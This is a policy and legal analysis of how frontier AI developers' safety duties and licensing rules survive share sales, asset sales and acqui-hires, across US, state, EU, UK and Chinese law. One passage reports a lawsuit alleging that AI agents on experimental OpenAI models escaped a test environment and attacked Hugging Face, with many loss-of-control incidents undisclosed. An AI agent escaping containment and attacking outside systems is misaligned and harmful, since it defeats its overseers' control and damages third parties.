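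The administration says that the framework is voluntary and that the export controls were a separate response to a particular danger. Kessler told the House committee that the June letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He expected the government to develop more rules on releases, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". S&P Global reported that when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's path. That answer makes it hard to treat the framework and the export controls as unrelated.

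The Center is right about the pressure on developers, but "licensing" overstates the government's authority. For 18 days, Anthropic could not lawfully give foreigners access to two models without a license, which is a real but narrow example of licensing. OpenAI would have broken no published rule if it had refused the request and released GPT-5.6 to everyone. It had good reason to fear a similar letter, but a threat of future controls is different from a standing duty to obtain consent. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

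A Biden-era rule came closer to a standing license. It would have added the weights of advanced models to the export control list. Exporters would have had to consider the control for each covered model, even if the government had not sent them a private letter. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

### What a new owner would inherit

If a company had bought all of Anthropic's shares in July 2026, the three commitments would still have been Anthropic's, and Commerce could still have threatened to restore the controls. But neither side has published the detailed terms, and a promise to "work with" the government on standards is so loose that a new board could do much less without clearly breaking it. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter also set no criteria for restoring the controls and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

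Anthropic's own announcement is more specific. The company promised to give government evaluators early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. It also promised a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research, without giving a figure. These promises are useful, but a new owner could greatly reduce the staff and computing power and still say it was keeping the promises.

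If the buyer had acquired the models instead of the company, it would not have made any of these commitments. Commerce could have sent it a new letter, but the negotiations would have had to start over. The approval of GPT-5.6 would be no easier to transfer, since OpenAI did not receive a permit with terms a buyer could take over.

This discretion arguably binds a new owner better than a license does, as long as officials remain interested and the courts accept their use of export law. The government can threaten whoever controls the model without having to show that the sale transferred any duty. But a later administration could lose interest without repealing anything. Holtec, by contrast, could not change the conditions on the Palisades license without the NRC's approval.

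### Proposals for licenses and testing

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a one-page framework under which an independent oversight body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. Licensees would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. A regulator could have applied these conditions to a new owner, but the framework did not address sales or changes in control.

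The senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, is narrower. It would create a Department of Energy program to test the most advanced AI systems, and would forbid anyone to deploy such a system without complying with the program, under a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer would have to take part in the program but would not need a license to stay in business. A buyer that deployed the system would itself have to comply.

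The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it adds duties as those companies grow. The thresholds in the table cover the previous three years and include a developer's affiliates.

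| Class of developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, report serious safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Follow a published safety framework, have a yearly audit, register |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organization |

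The bill would license the organizations that check developers, not developers. The closest thing to a developer's license is registration, which would require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement and pay a fee in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. A developer that did so without meeting these requirements could face a penalty of $10,000 a day. But the Commerce Department could not reject a complete statement because it thought the owner unfit.

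A large developer would have to renew the statement by the date it transferred ownership of a frontier model, and also after a material change in the information reported. The statement would name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more in a private company, but only owners of at least 50 percent of a publicly traded one, so an investor could buy 49 percent of a public company without being named. By comparison, the FDIC can presume that an investor with at least 10 percent of a bank controls it.

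After a share sale, the developer would keep all of its duties under the bill. Its new owners could rewrite the safety framework, as they could under New York's law, but the new version would have to meet minimum requirements set by federal regulation.

The bill's definitions leave a gap for asset sales. They define a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. Read literally, this would exclude a company that bought a finished model and only ran it, but would still include the seller, which no longer had the model. The definition of an affiliate also seems to omit a direct parent company, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary." A buyer's lawyers would notice these gaps, which look like drafting mistakes that Congress could easily correct.

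The bill expressly binds successors only in its provision on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of both. It would also normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs. The order would initially last at most 45 days in most cases, and could then be renewed for up to 90 days at a time. It could therefore restrict a new owner temporarily, but it could not require the new owner to keep the seller's ordinary safety practices.

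The verification rules could do more to protect those practices. A very large developer's verifier would have to report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Commerce could also require an extra assessment after a "substantial modification" to the developer's operations. The bill does not list a takeover as a reason for an extra assessment, but officials could reasonably order one if a new owner dismissed much of the safety staff.

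The FRONTIER Act would also change how the government responds to another case like Fable 5. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. Commerce might still try to use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage. Another part of the bill would bar states from imposing new approval requirements on developers to reduce catastrophic risks, so a state could not easily create the license that Congress had left out.

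Other proposals would let the government stop a model without requiring its developer to hold any kind of license. A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

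Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligent AI instead of licensing its developers. A ban does not need special rules for successors, because a buyer that built a forbidden system would itself break the law, and there is no licensed activity for a new owner to take over. The bill has not become law, and any of these bills still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

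### Should frontier developers need a license?

Calls to license frontier AI predate the events of 2026. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke those licenses. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly, and that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release. A regulator that waits for evidence of harm may therefore act too late. They proposed safety standards and reporting duties, and suggested that governments consider requiring a license to deploy, or even train, the riskiest models.

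Developers now support parts of this program. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute. Neither proposal requires the company itself to hold a license, so neither would on its own give a regulator a say in who owns the company next.

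Critics reply that large developers favor regulation because they can afford it and their rivals can't. In 2023, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. The secret federal framework has revived this concern. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview that big companies received. Published rules would remove that advantage, and high thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would spare most small companies. But the Act's thresholds could only be raised, so as training becomes cheaper, a company could build a dangerous model and remain below them.

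A second objection is that agencies don't know enough to judge frontier models. The Fable episode gives this some support, if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do what alarmed the government. But the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the company's old and new safeguards within about two weeks, and Anthropic says the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. This suggests the government had some of the expertise it needed but may not have used it well before acting. A license would not solve this problem, but a regular review would give the experts time to test a model before its release. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers instead, but Commerce would still have to decide which verifiers were competent.

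The objection that dangerous models can come from developers outside the system is harder to answer. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that reproduced the Fable exploit in Anthropic's tests, and a US license would not have prevented its development. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run or modify the model, and a later change in the developer's ownership does not affect existing copies. Supporters of licensing can reply that even a short delay before others match the best models gives defenders time to prepare. This is a fair argument for reviewing new models before release, but it supports ownership rules only for models a company still controls.

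Licensing could also give politicians too much power over AI companies. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could give its own party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company's release to help a competitor. The promises that Nexstar and Skydance made to the FCC show that this concern is realistic. The Center proposes that Congress require disclosure and court review of any restriction. Those safeguards would help, but court review can come too late, as it did for Nexstar's opponents.

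## Existing rules that apply when an AI developer changes owner

A company can buy a frontier developer in the United States without any AI regulator's consent, but other laws may apply. New York's AI law will require a filing. Charity law gives two state attorneys general a say over OpenAI, because a nonprofit controls it. Only national security law lets a government forbid a deal without going to court, and it has little to do with the developer's safety promises.

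### New York's disclosure statement

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement under section 1428 of the New York General Business Law to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The developer must renew the statement when a frontier model changes owners, every two years, and whenever the information changes materially.

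The statement must list every owner with at least 5 percent of a privately held developer or 50 percent of a publicly traded one, the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owned 5 percent or more in the previous five years. If a buyer takes over a model, the change of ownership triggers a renewal. If the buyer instead acquires all the developer's shares, the model stays with the same company, but the developer has to update its list of owners.

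This is a weak notice regime. The section does not require notice before a sale or set a deadline for renewing the statement afterwards, so the state may learn of a sale only after it has closed. The Department of Financial Services, which will receive the statements, has much more power in its older role, where new owners of banks and insurers licensed by New York need its approval.

The department must hold a hearing before it can charge the $1,000 daily penalty, which also applies to false information. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The attorney general could perhaps seek more, because the law's penalty of up to $1 million also covers failure to transmit a required document, and a disclosure statement arguably counts as one.

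The new office that will run the system made its first full-time hire in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By mid-November it had opened registration, and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office can write rules that add reporting requirements and could probably use this power to require notice before a sale, but it would need new legislation to refuse a buyer.

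### The buyer clause that New York repealed

Under the original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model from its developer became the "large developer" and took on all of that developer's duties. These included keeping a written safety protocol and not deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

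The clause applied only if the seller kept none of its rights, so a seller that reserved a right to use the model would have remained the responsible developer even if the buyer ran it from then on. In an outright sale, the duties would have moved to the buyer automatically, with no regulatory review required.

The clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

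That amendment repealed the entire original article. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced it, has no clause on transfers and defines a frontier developer by who trained the model. It therefore leaves the same gap for asset sales as the FRONTIER Act. The legislature may have dropped the transfer clause by accident, since it was replacing the whole article and borrowed California's definitions.

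In many sales the loss won't matter for long, because a company that buys a frontier model usually wants to build the next one and becomes a frontier developer itself when it starts a large enough training run. The loss matters more when the buyer only operates the model or modifies it slightly. The state could argue that such a buyer must at least file a disclosure statement, because the $1,000 penalty applies to "any person" who operates a large frontier model without one. It would have a harder time arguing that the buyer must publish and follow a safety framework, because that duty falls only on large frontier developers.

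### California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the act also defines a frontier developer by who trained the model. The act has no procedure for a change of owner. After a share sale, a large developer must still publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The new owners can rewrite the framework on much the same terms as in New York.

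A sale can still change a developer's duties because of the revenue threshold. Like New York, California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. These include anyone who controls the developer, according to the definition reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. Suppose a startup with $50 million in revenue has trained a frontier model. If a big technology company buys it, the startup becomes a large developer and needs a framework it didn't need before.

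It is more worrying if the technology company later sells the startup to a buyer with little revenue, because the startup can then fall below the threshold again. The startup must still publish a report with each new model, but it no longer has to have a framework, so the state can't penalize it for ignoring the old one.

The European Union's AI Act applies to the "provider" of a model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Providers of the most powerful models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model.

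The EU AI Act does not require a new owner to get approval. After a share sale, the provider is the same company with the same duties. It is less clear whether a company that buys only a finished model counts as its provider, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. Regulators would probably treat the buyer as the provider if it sold the model under its own name, since otherwise nobody selling the model in Europe would be responsible for it. The seller's signature on the EU's voluntary code of practice, which many developers use to show that they comply, would not cover the buyer. The buyer would have to sign the code itself or prove its compliance some other way.

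### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025, it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised in return.

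OpenAI's nonprofit holds special Class N shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, so a buyer of all the ordinary shares could not choose the board. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an assessment by lawyers and advocates who had opposed the original plan. The nonprofit would choose the replacements. A buyer therefore needs the nonprofit's cooperation to gain control, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself or its material assets.

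Paragraph 19 of the memorandum requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company. The same requirement applies to a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

Under paragraph 20, the attorney general can hire experts to review the deal at the nonprofit's expense. A notice does not count as filed until it includes all the material facts, so the attorney general can delay the start of the 21 days by pointing out what is missing. The OCC has a similar power when a bank's buyer submits an incomplete notice.

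The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general the power to refuse consent, so to stop a sale he would have to sue under charity law or another statute. He can still do so, because the memorandum reserves all his rights and doesn't settle either side's position on any later transaction. Three weeks is a short time to prepare such a case, but a buyer that wanted to close quickly would have good reason to negotiate with him first.

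The list in paragraph 19 also omits asset sales, although paragraph 7 requires the nonprofit's approval for a sale of material assets. If the company sold its models while keeping the same shareholders and directors, the nonprofit would have to approve the sale but might not have to notify the attorney general under this agreement. The list does not directly cover a decision by the nonprofit to give up its Class N shares either, though the nonprofit would struggle to argue that surrendering the power to appoint the board was not a change of control.

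The agreement's main safety provisions depend on the nonprofit. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A contract between the nonprofit and the company in effect gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions.

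If someone bought the ordinary shares and the nonprofit kept its Class N shares, these arrangements would continue. A company that bought the models instead would have a different charter and no contract with the committee. The memorandum would not bind that company, because paragraph 23 limits its terms to the named parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, and it has no clause binding successors or assigns. Paragraph 27 prevents either party from ending the agreement without the other's written consent, but it doesn't oblige a buyer to do anything. The attorney general's best chance of binding a buyer would be to get it to sign a new agreement before the sale closed.

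### Delaware's conditions and the first year

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the restructuring for more than a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she obtained as a condition of not objecting. They largely match California's, including the safety committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant corporate governance changes. Not For Private Gain interprets the two states' documents as giving both the 21-day notice and the right to hire experts. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, so a buyer could face a challenge in either state.

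OpenAI agreed to have a second director serving only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and it met that deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the first year by critics of the company, criticizes OpenAI for appointing him only about six weeks before the deadline. The timing seems less important than the overlap between the two boards, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A sale would need the nonprofit's consent, and most of the people deciding whether to give it would also be directors of the company being sold.

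The critics are less convincing about the safety committee. The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to staff and fund it properly, although they write that the agreement does. Not For Private Gain had recommended full-time staff for the committee as one of five signs to look for in the first year, because part-time directors could hardly oversee a company with thousands of employees alone. The critics also object that OpenAI has dissolved several safety teams, including the one preparing for severe risks. The agreement does not protect any particular team, so a new owner could make similar cuts without breaching it.

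The agreement also leaves most commercial deals to OpenAI. About two months after signing it, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which OpenAI's chief executive, its president and another director held shares. A coalition of advocacy groups asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. Such a contract may raise questions under charity law, but it isn't one of the events that require 21 days' notice.

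### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he alleges about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

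OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which apply to any business, rather than on the 2025 agreement. One likely reason is that the agreement mostly covers who governs OpenAI, has little on how it should test its models, and sets no penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General can seek $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. He is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits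 from the alleged violations.

The complaint also raises doubts about how much information the agreement secures. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office quarterly meetings with senior staff and timely information about its operations. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

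The suit could bind a new owner more firmly than the agreement does. If someone bought the company's shares, the company would still have to pay any penalties and obey any court order. A judge or a settlement could also extend the order to successors, which might include a buyer of the models.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public is less useful for this purpose. Like the FTC's warnings about privacy promises, it depends on a company's actions contradicting its statements, so a new owner could avoid similar claims in future by promising less.

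### National security reviews of AI deals

Governments can block some AI deals under laws on investment and national security. The British, American and Chinese laws differ most in which buyers they cover.

| Country | Main deals covered | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Purchases by any buyer, British or foreign, that raise national security concerns | Ministers can block or reverse the deal |
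| United States | Foreign control of a US business, and some smaller foreign investments | The president can block or reverse the deal |
| China | Foreign investment that may affect national security | The government can prohibit or reverse the deal |

The UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, is the closest of these to the approval regimes for reactors and radio stations. Artificial intelligence is one of 17 sensitive sectors in which a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before taking more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, and again before passing 50 percent or reaching 75 percent. A deal that closes without the required approval is void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to 5 percent of its worldwide revenue or £10 million, whichever is higher. Ministers can also call in other deals for review, including purchases of assets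 such as software or intellectual property.

In the year to March 2025, the government received 1,143 notifications across all sectors. It called in 56 deals for a full review and issued 17 final orders, most of which imposed conditions instead of blocking the deal. In 2022, it used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company, because the technology could have had military uses. The Act applied even though no company had changed hands, so it covers much more than a law limited to share sales.

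In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases. It can also review smaller investments in businesses with critical technology or sensitive personal data if the investor gains certain rights, such as a board seat. CFIUS often negotiates an agreement with the parties, such as one that keeps foreign owners away from particular technology, and can fine them for breaking the agreement. If an agreement isn't enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that a fund backed by Saudi Arabia's state oil company had to sell its stake in Rain AI, an American chip startup, after a CFIUS review.

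In April 2026, China's economic planning agency prohibited Meta from buying Manus, a company known for an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research, and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Manus was founded in China but had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta had announced the purchase in December 2025, at a reported price of more than $2 billion. In January, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Meta maintained that the deal was lawful. The case suggests that an AI company may remain subject to the government of the country where it was founded, even after moving its headquarters abroad.

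Under these laws, a government reviews whether a purchase would give someone technology, data or influence that they could use against the country. Some safety practices affect that risk, so a government might reasonably require a buyer to guard a model's weights against theft, or to keep giving officials early access for cyber tests. It would have more trouble justifying a condition that the developer keep publishing its safety evaluations or pay for research on deceptive models, unless it could show that dropping them would threaten national security.

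A buyer's nationality does not reliably predict how it will treat safety. An allied country's pension fund might keep a developer's safety policies, while an American competitor might abandon them within weeks. CFIUS could review the pension fund's purchase but not the competitor's. The UK can review domestic buyers, but it must still find a risk to national security.

### SpaceX buys xAI

On February 2, 2026, SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI, the frontier developer that makes the Grok chatbot. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and made it a subsidiary of SpaceX. Elon Musk controlled both companies.

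When SpaceX bought xAI, no US authority was responsible for checking whether it would keep xAI's safety practices. Antitrust officials could have considered only the deal's effect on competition. CFIUS had no obvious role because the buyer was an American company with the same controlling owner as xAI. SB 53 was in force but does not provide for review of ownership changes, and section 1428 would not take effect for almost a year. xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and had no nonprofit parent, so the kind of charity review that OpenAI faced did not apply.

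Bonta had opened a California inquiry into xAI less than three weeks earlier, over sexualized images that Grok had made of real people without their consent. The inquiry could lead to penalties or a court order against xAI, but it gave him no right to review the company's new owner.

Even under a licensing system, regulators might not have examined the deal closely. If xAI had held radio licenses, the FCC could have treated the transfer as pro forma, because Musk would have remained in control. The NRC would have reviewed a reactor licensee's new parent company, but only to determine whether the change affected the licensee's qualifications. Under either approach, the regulator might not have noticed that a developer's safety staff now had to compete for money and attention inside a rocket company.

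xAI had published a risk management framework in August 2025, about three months after its own deadline. Under it, the company aimed to release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Another threshold allowed a model to be dishonest in up to half of the cases on a test called MASK.

xAI still had to have a framework after the sale, because SB 53 had made one compulsory for large developers a month earlier. But SpaceX could now decide what was in the framework and loosen either threshold without anyone's consent.

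In May 2026, Musk said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that its products would become part of SpaceX. If SpaceX absorbs xAI through a merger, it should inherit xAI's legal duties along with its debts. If SpaceX instead takes over the models as assets and closes xAI, it will not literally be the legal person that trained them, so SB 53 will not clearly apply to SpaceX until it starts training a frontier model of its own.

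## How AI work can move without a change of owner

A nuclear reactor stays on its site, so a company that wants to run it has to deal with whoever holds the license. A radio frequency is similarly exclusive, because two stations using it in the same area would interfere with each other. But an AI developer can give another company a copy of a model's weights and keep using the original. The people who know how to build the next model can also resign and take that knowledge with them, without any sale for a regulator to review.

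An approval rule can apply to share purchases, changes in de facto control, or transfers of the licensed facility. The table applies each kind of rule to four ways of moving AI work. It assumes that the original developer holds a license and that the "facility" is the licensed model.

| What happens | Share purchase rule | De facto control rule | Facility transfer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different company trains the next model | No | No | No |
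| An investor takes a large minority stake, with veto rights or control over computing power | Only above the threshold | Possibly | No |
| The developer publishes the model's weights | No | No | Doubtful |
| Another company licenses a copy of the model and hires the staff | No | Probably not | Only if the rule covers copies |

### New companies, minority stakes and published weights

The owner of a licensed developer could set up a second company and train the next model there. The first company would keep its license, its old model and its conditions, and nobody would have bought or transferred anything. This is less of a problem if the law requires a license for training, because the second company would need its own and the regulator could impose the same conditions again. Duties that bind only one named company are easier to avoid this way. The new company could also have a different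 owner. A group of OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021, for example, and OpenAI's ownership did not change.

An investor can also gain influence over a developer without buying control, for example by supplying most of its computing power. A rule based on voting shares, such as the 25 percent threshold in bank law, can miss this influence. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which generally carry no votes. Either company could own a large part of Anthropic without reaching the threshold.

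A test of de facto control could cover such an investor, but the result is hard to predict. UK merger law starts from a lower level of control, "material influence", which the law firm Weil describes as an ability to influence a business's commercial policy. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began asking for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not gained de facto control since. Microsoft had an exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, and a right of first refusal over new computing capacity. But according to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA found that changes to the agreement had made OpenAI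 less reliant on Microsoft for computing. Under the FCC's *Intermountain Microwave* factors, Microsoft would probably also lack de facto control, since OpenAI hired its own staff and ran its own operations.

A regulator could treat the publication of a model's weights as a transfer of the facility to everyone who downloads them. But it would have no acquirer to review and nobody to accept conditions. It would have to review the release before publication, because it could not recall the copies afterward. Publication also makes it easier to take over a developer's work, since a rival that already has the model needs only the staff.

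If the weights are private, the rival can hire the developer's staff and license a copy. "Acqui-hiring" once meant buying a failed startup's assets and employing its people, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). In the newer version, a large technology company hires a startup's core team and takes a nonexclusive license to its technology, sometimes for billions of dollars. The startup survives with the same shareholders and keeps the original copy of everything it made.

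### Microsoft hires Inflection's staff

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. The company trained its own models and used them to run Pi, a chatbot it promoted for its emotional intelligence. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's employees. The CMA understood that Microsoft had hired almost the whole team. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.

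The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists four agreements that went with the job offers:

- Microsoft bought a nonexclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property.
- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit.
- Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection some of its former employees as technical support for a transition period.

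The CMA removed the prices from the published decision, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024) puts the deal at $650 million. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters.

Inflection still owned Pi and its models. It appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August it said it would limit how much free users could talk to Pi, to reduce the strain on its computers.

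Inflection's public safety promises also stayed with the company. In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. Microsoft happened to be one of the other six, so the people who moved still worked for a company that had made these commitments. If they had moved to a company that had never signed, the commitments would no longer have applied to their work. In May 2024, two months after losing almost everyone who built its models, Inflection signed a further set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

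The staff usually stay when a reactor is sold to a new owner, but Inflection lost most of its staff while keeping the same owner. If it had held a license with safety conditions, those conditions would still have bound the company after most of the people they were meant to govern had left.

### Why the CMA called it a merger and then cleared it

Microsoft argued that it had simply hired people. It said that each employee had decided individually whether to resign, that some had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that no offer depended on how many others accepted. It said it needed the license only so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued, and that Inflection still controlled its products and could license them to anyone. Microsoft concluded that it had acquired "bare assets", much like a company that buys equipment and recruits staff on the open market.

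UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, so a merger doesn't require the purchase of a company. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by acquiring the same things separately, and that part of Inflection's business had continued inside Microsoft. The team Microsoft had gained had established projects and shared ways of working, and could carry on developing AI products for consumers.

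The CMA considered the team and its know-how enough on their own to count as an enterprise. The license reinforced that conclusion, and the computing clusters were not necessary to it. The CMA reasoned that because AI technology goes out of date so quickly, intellectual property is unlikely to keep its competitive value without skilled people to develop it. Microsoft's job offers also depended on the waiver, so it is difficult to see the hiring as a series of unrelated decisions.

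The CMA's power to review the deal also depended on market share. Inflection did not meet the law's revenue test, so the CMA had to show that the two businesses together supplied at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK and that the deal had increased that share. It measured share by visits to chatbot websites and counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share. The combined share was between 60 and 70 percent, of which Inflection contributed no more than 5 percentage points. Inflection's share was so small that the deal could not have met this test if the buyer had no chatbot, even though such a buyer might have had less experience of AI safety than Microsoft.

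The CMA cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, after an initial investigation. Inflection had struggled to keep or increase its users, and rivals could copy its features if customers came to value them. Its plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and no potential customer the CMA heard from thought its models had features that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models. These are good reasons to expect little harm to competition, but they would matter little in a safety review, because a company that struggles to win customers can still employ people who know how to train a powerful model.

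The decision came more than five months after Microsoft announced the hiring. The CMA's own staff had spotted the deal and decided it needed investigating.

### Nvidia licenses Groq's technology

In December 2025, Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. The deal shows how American antitrust agencies respond to this structure, although Groq is not a frontier developer.

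Groq can still license its designs to other companies. In a letter to Nvidia, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued that this right had lost much of its value because Groq would struggle to keep improving its technology without the people who had left. The CMA reasoned similarly about Inflection. The senators put the deal's price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion.

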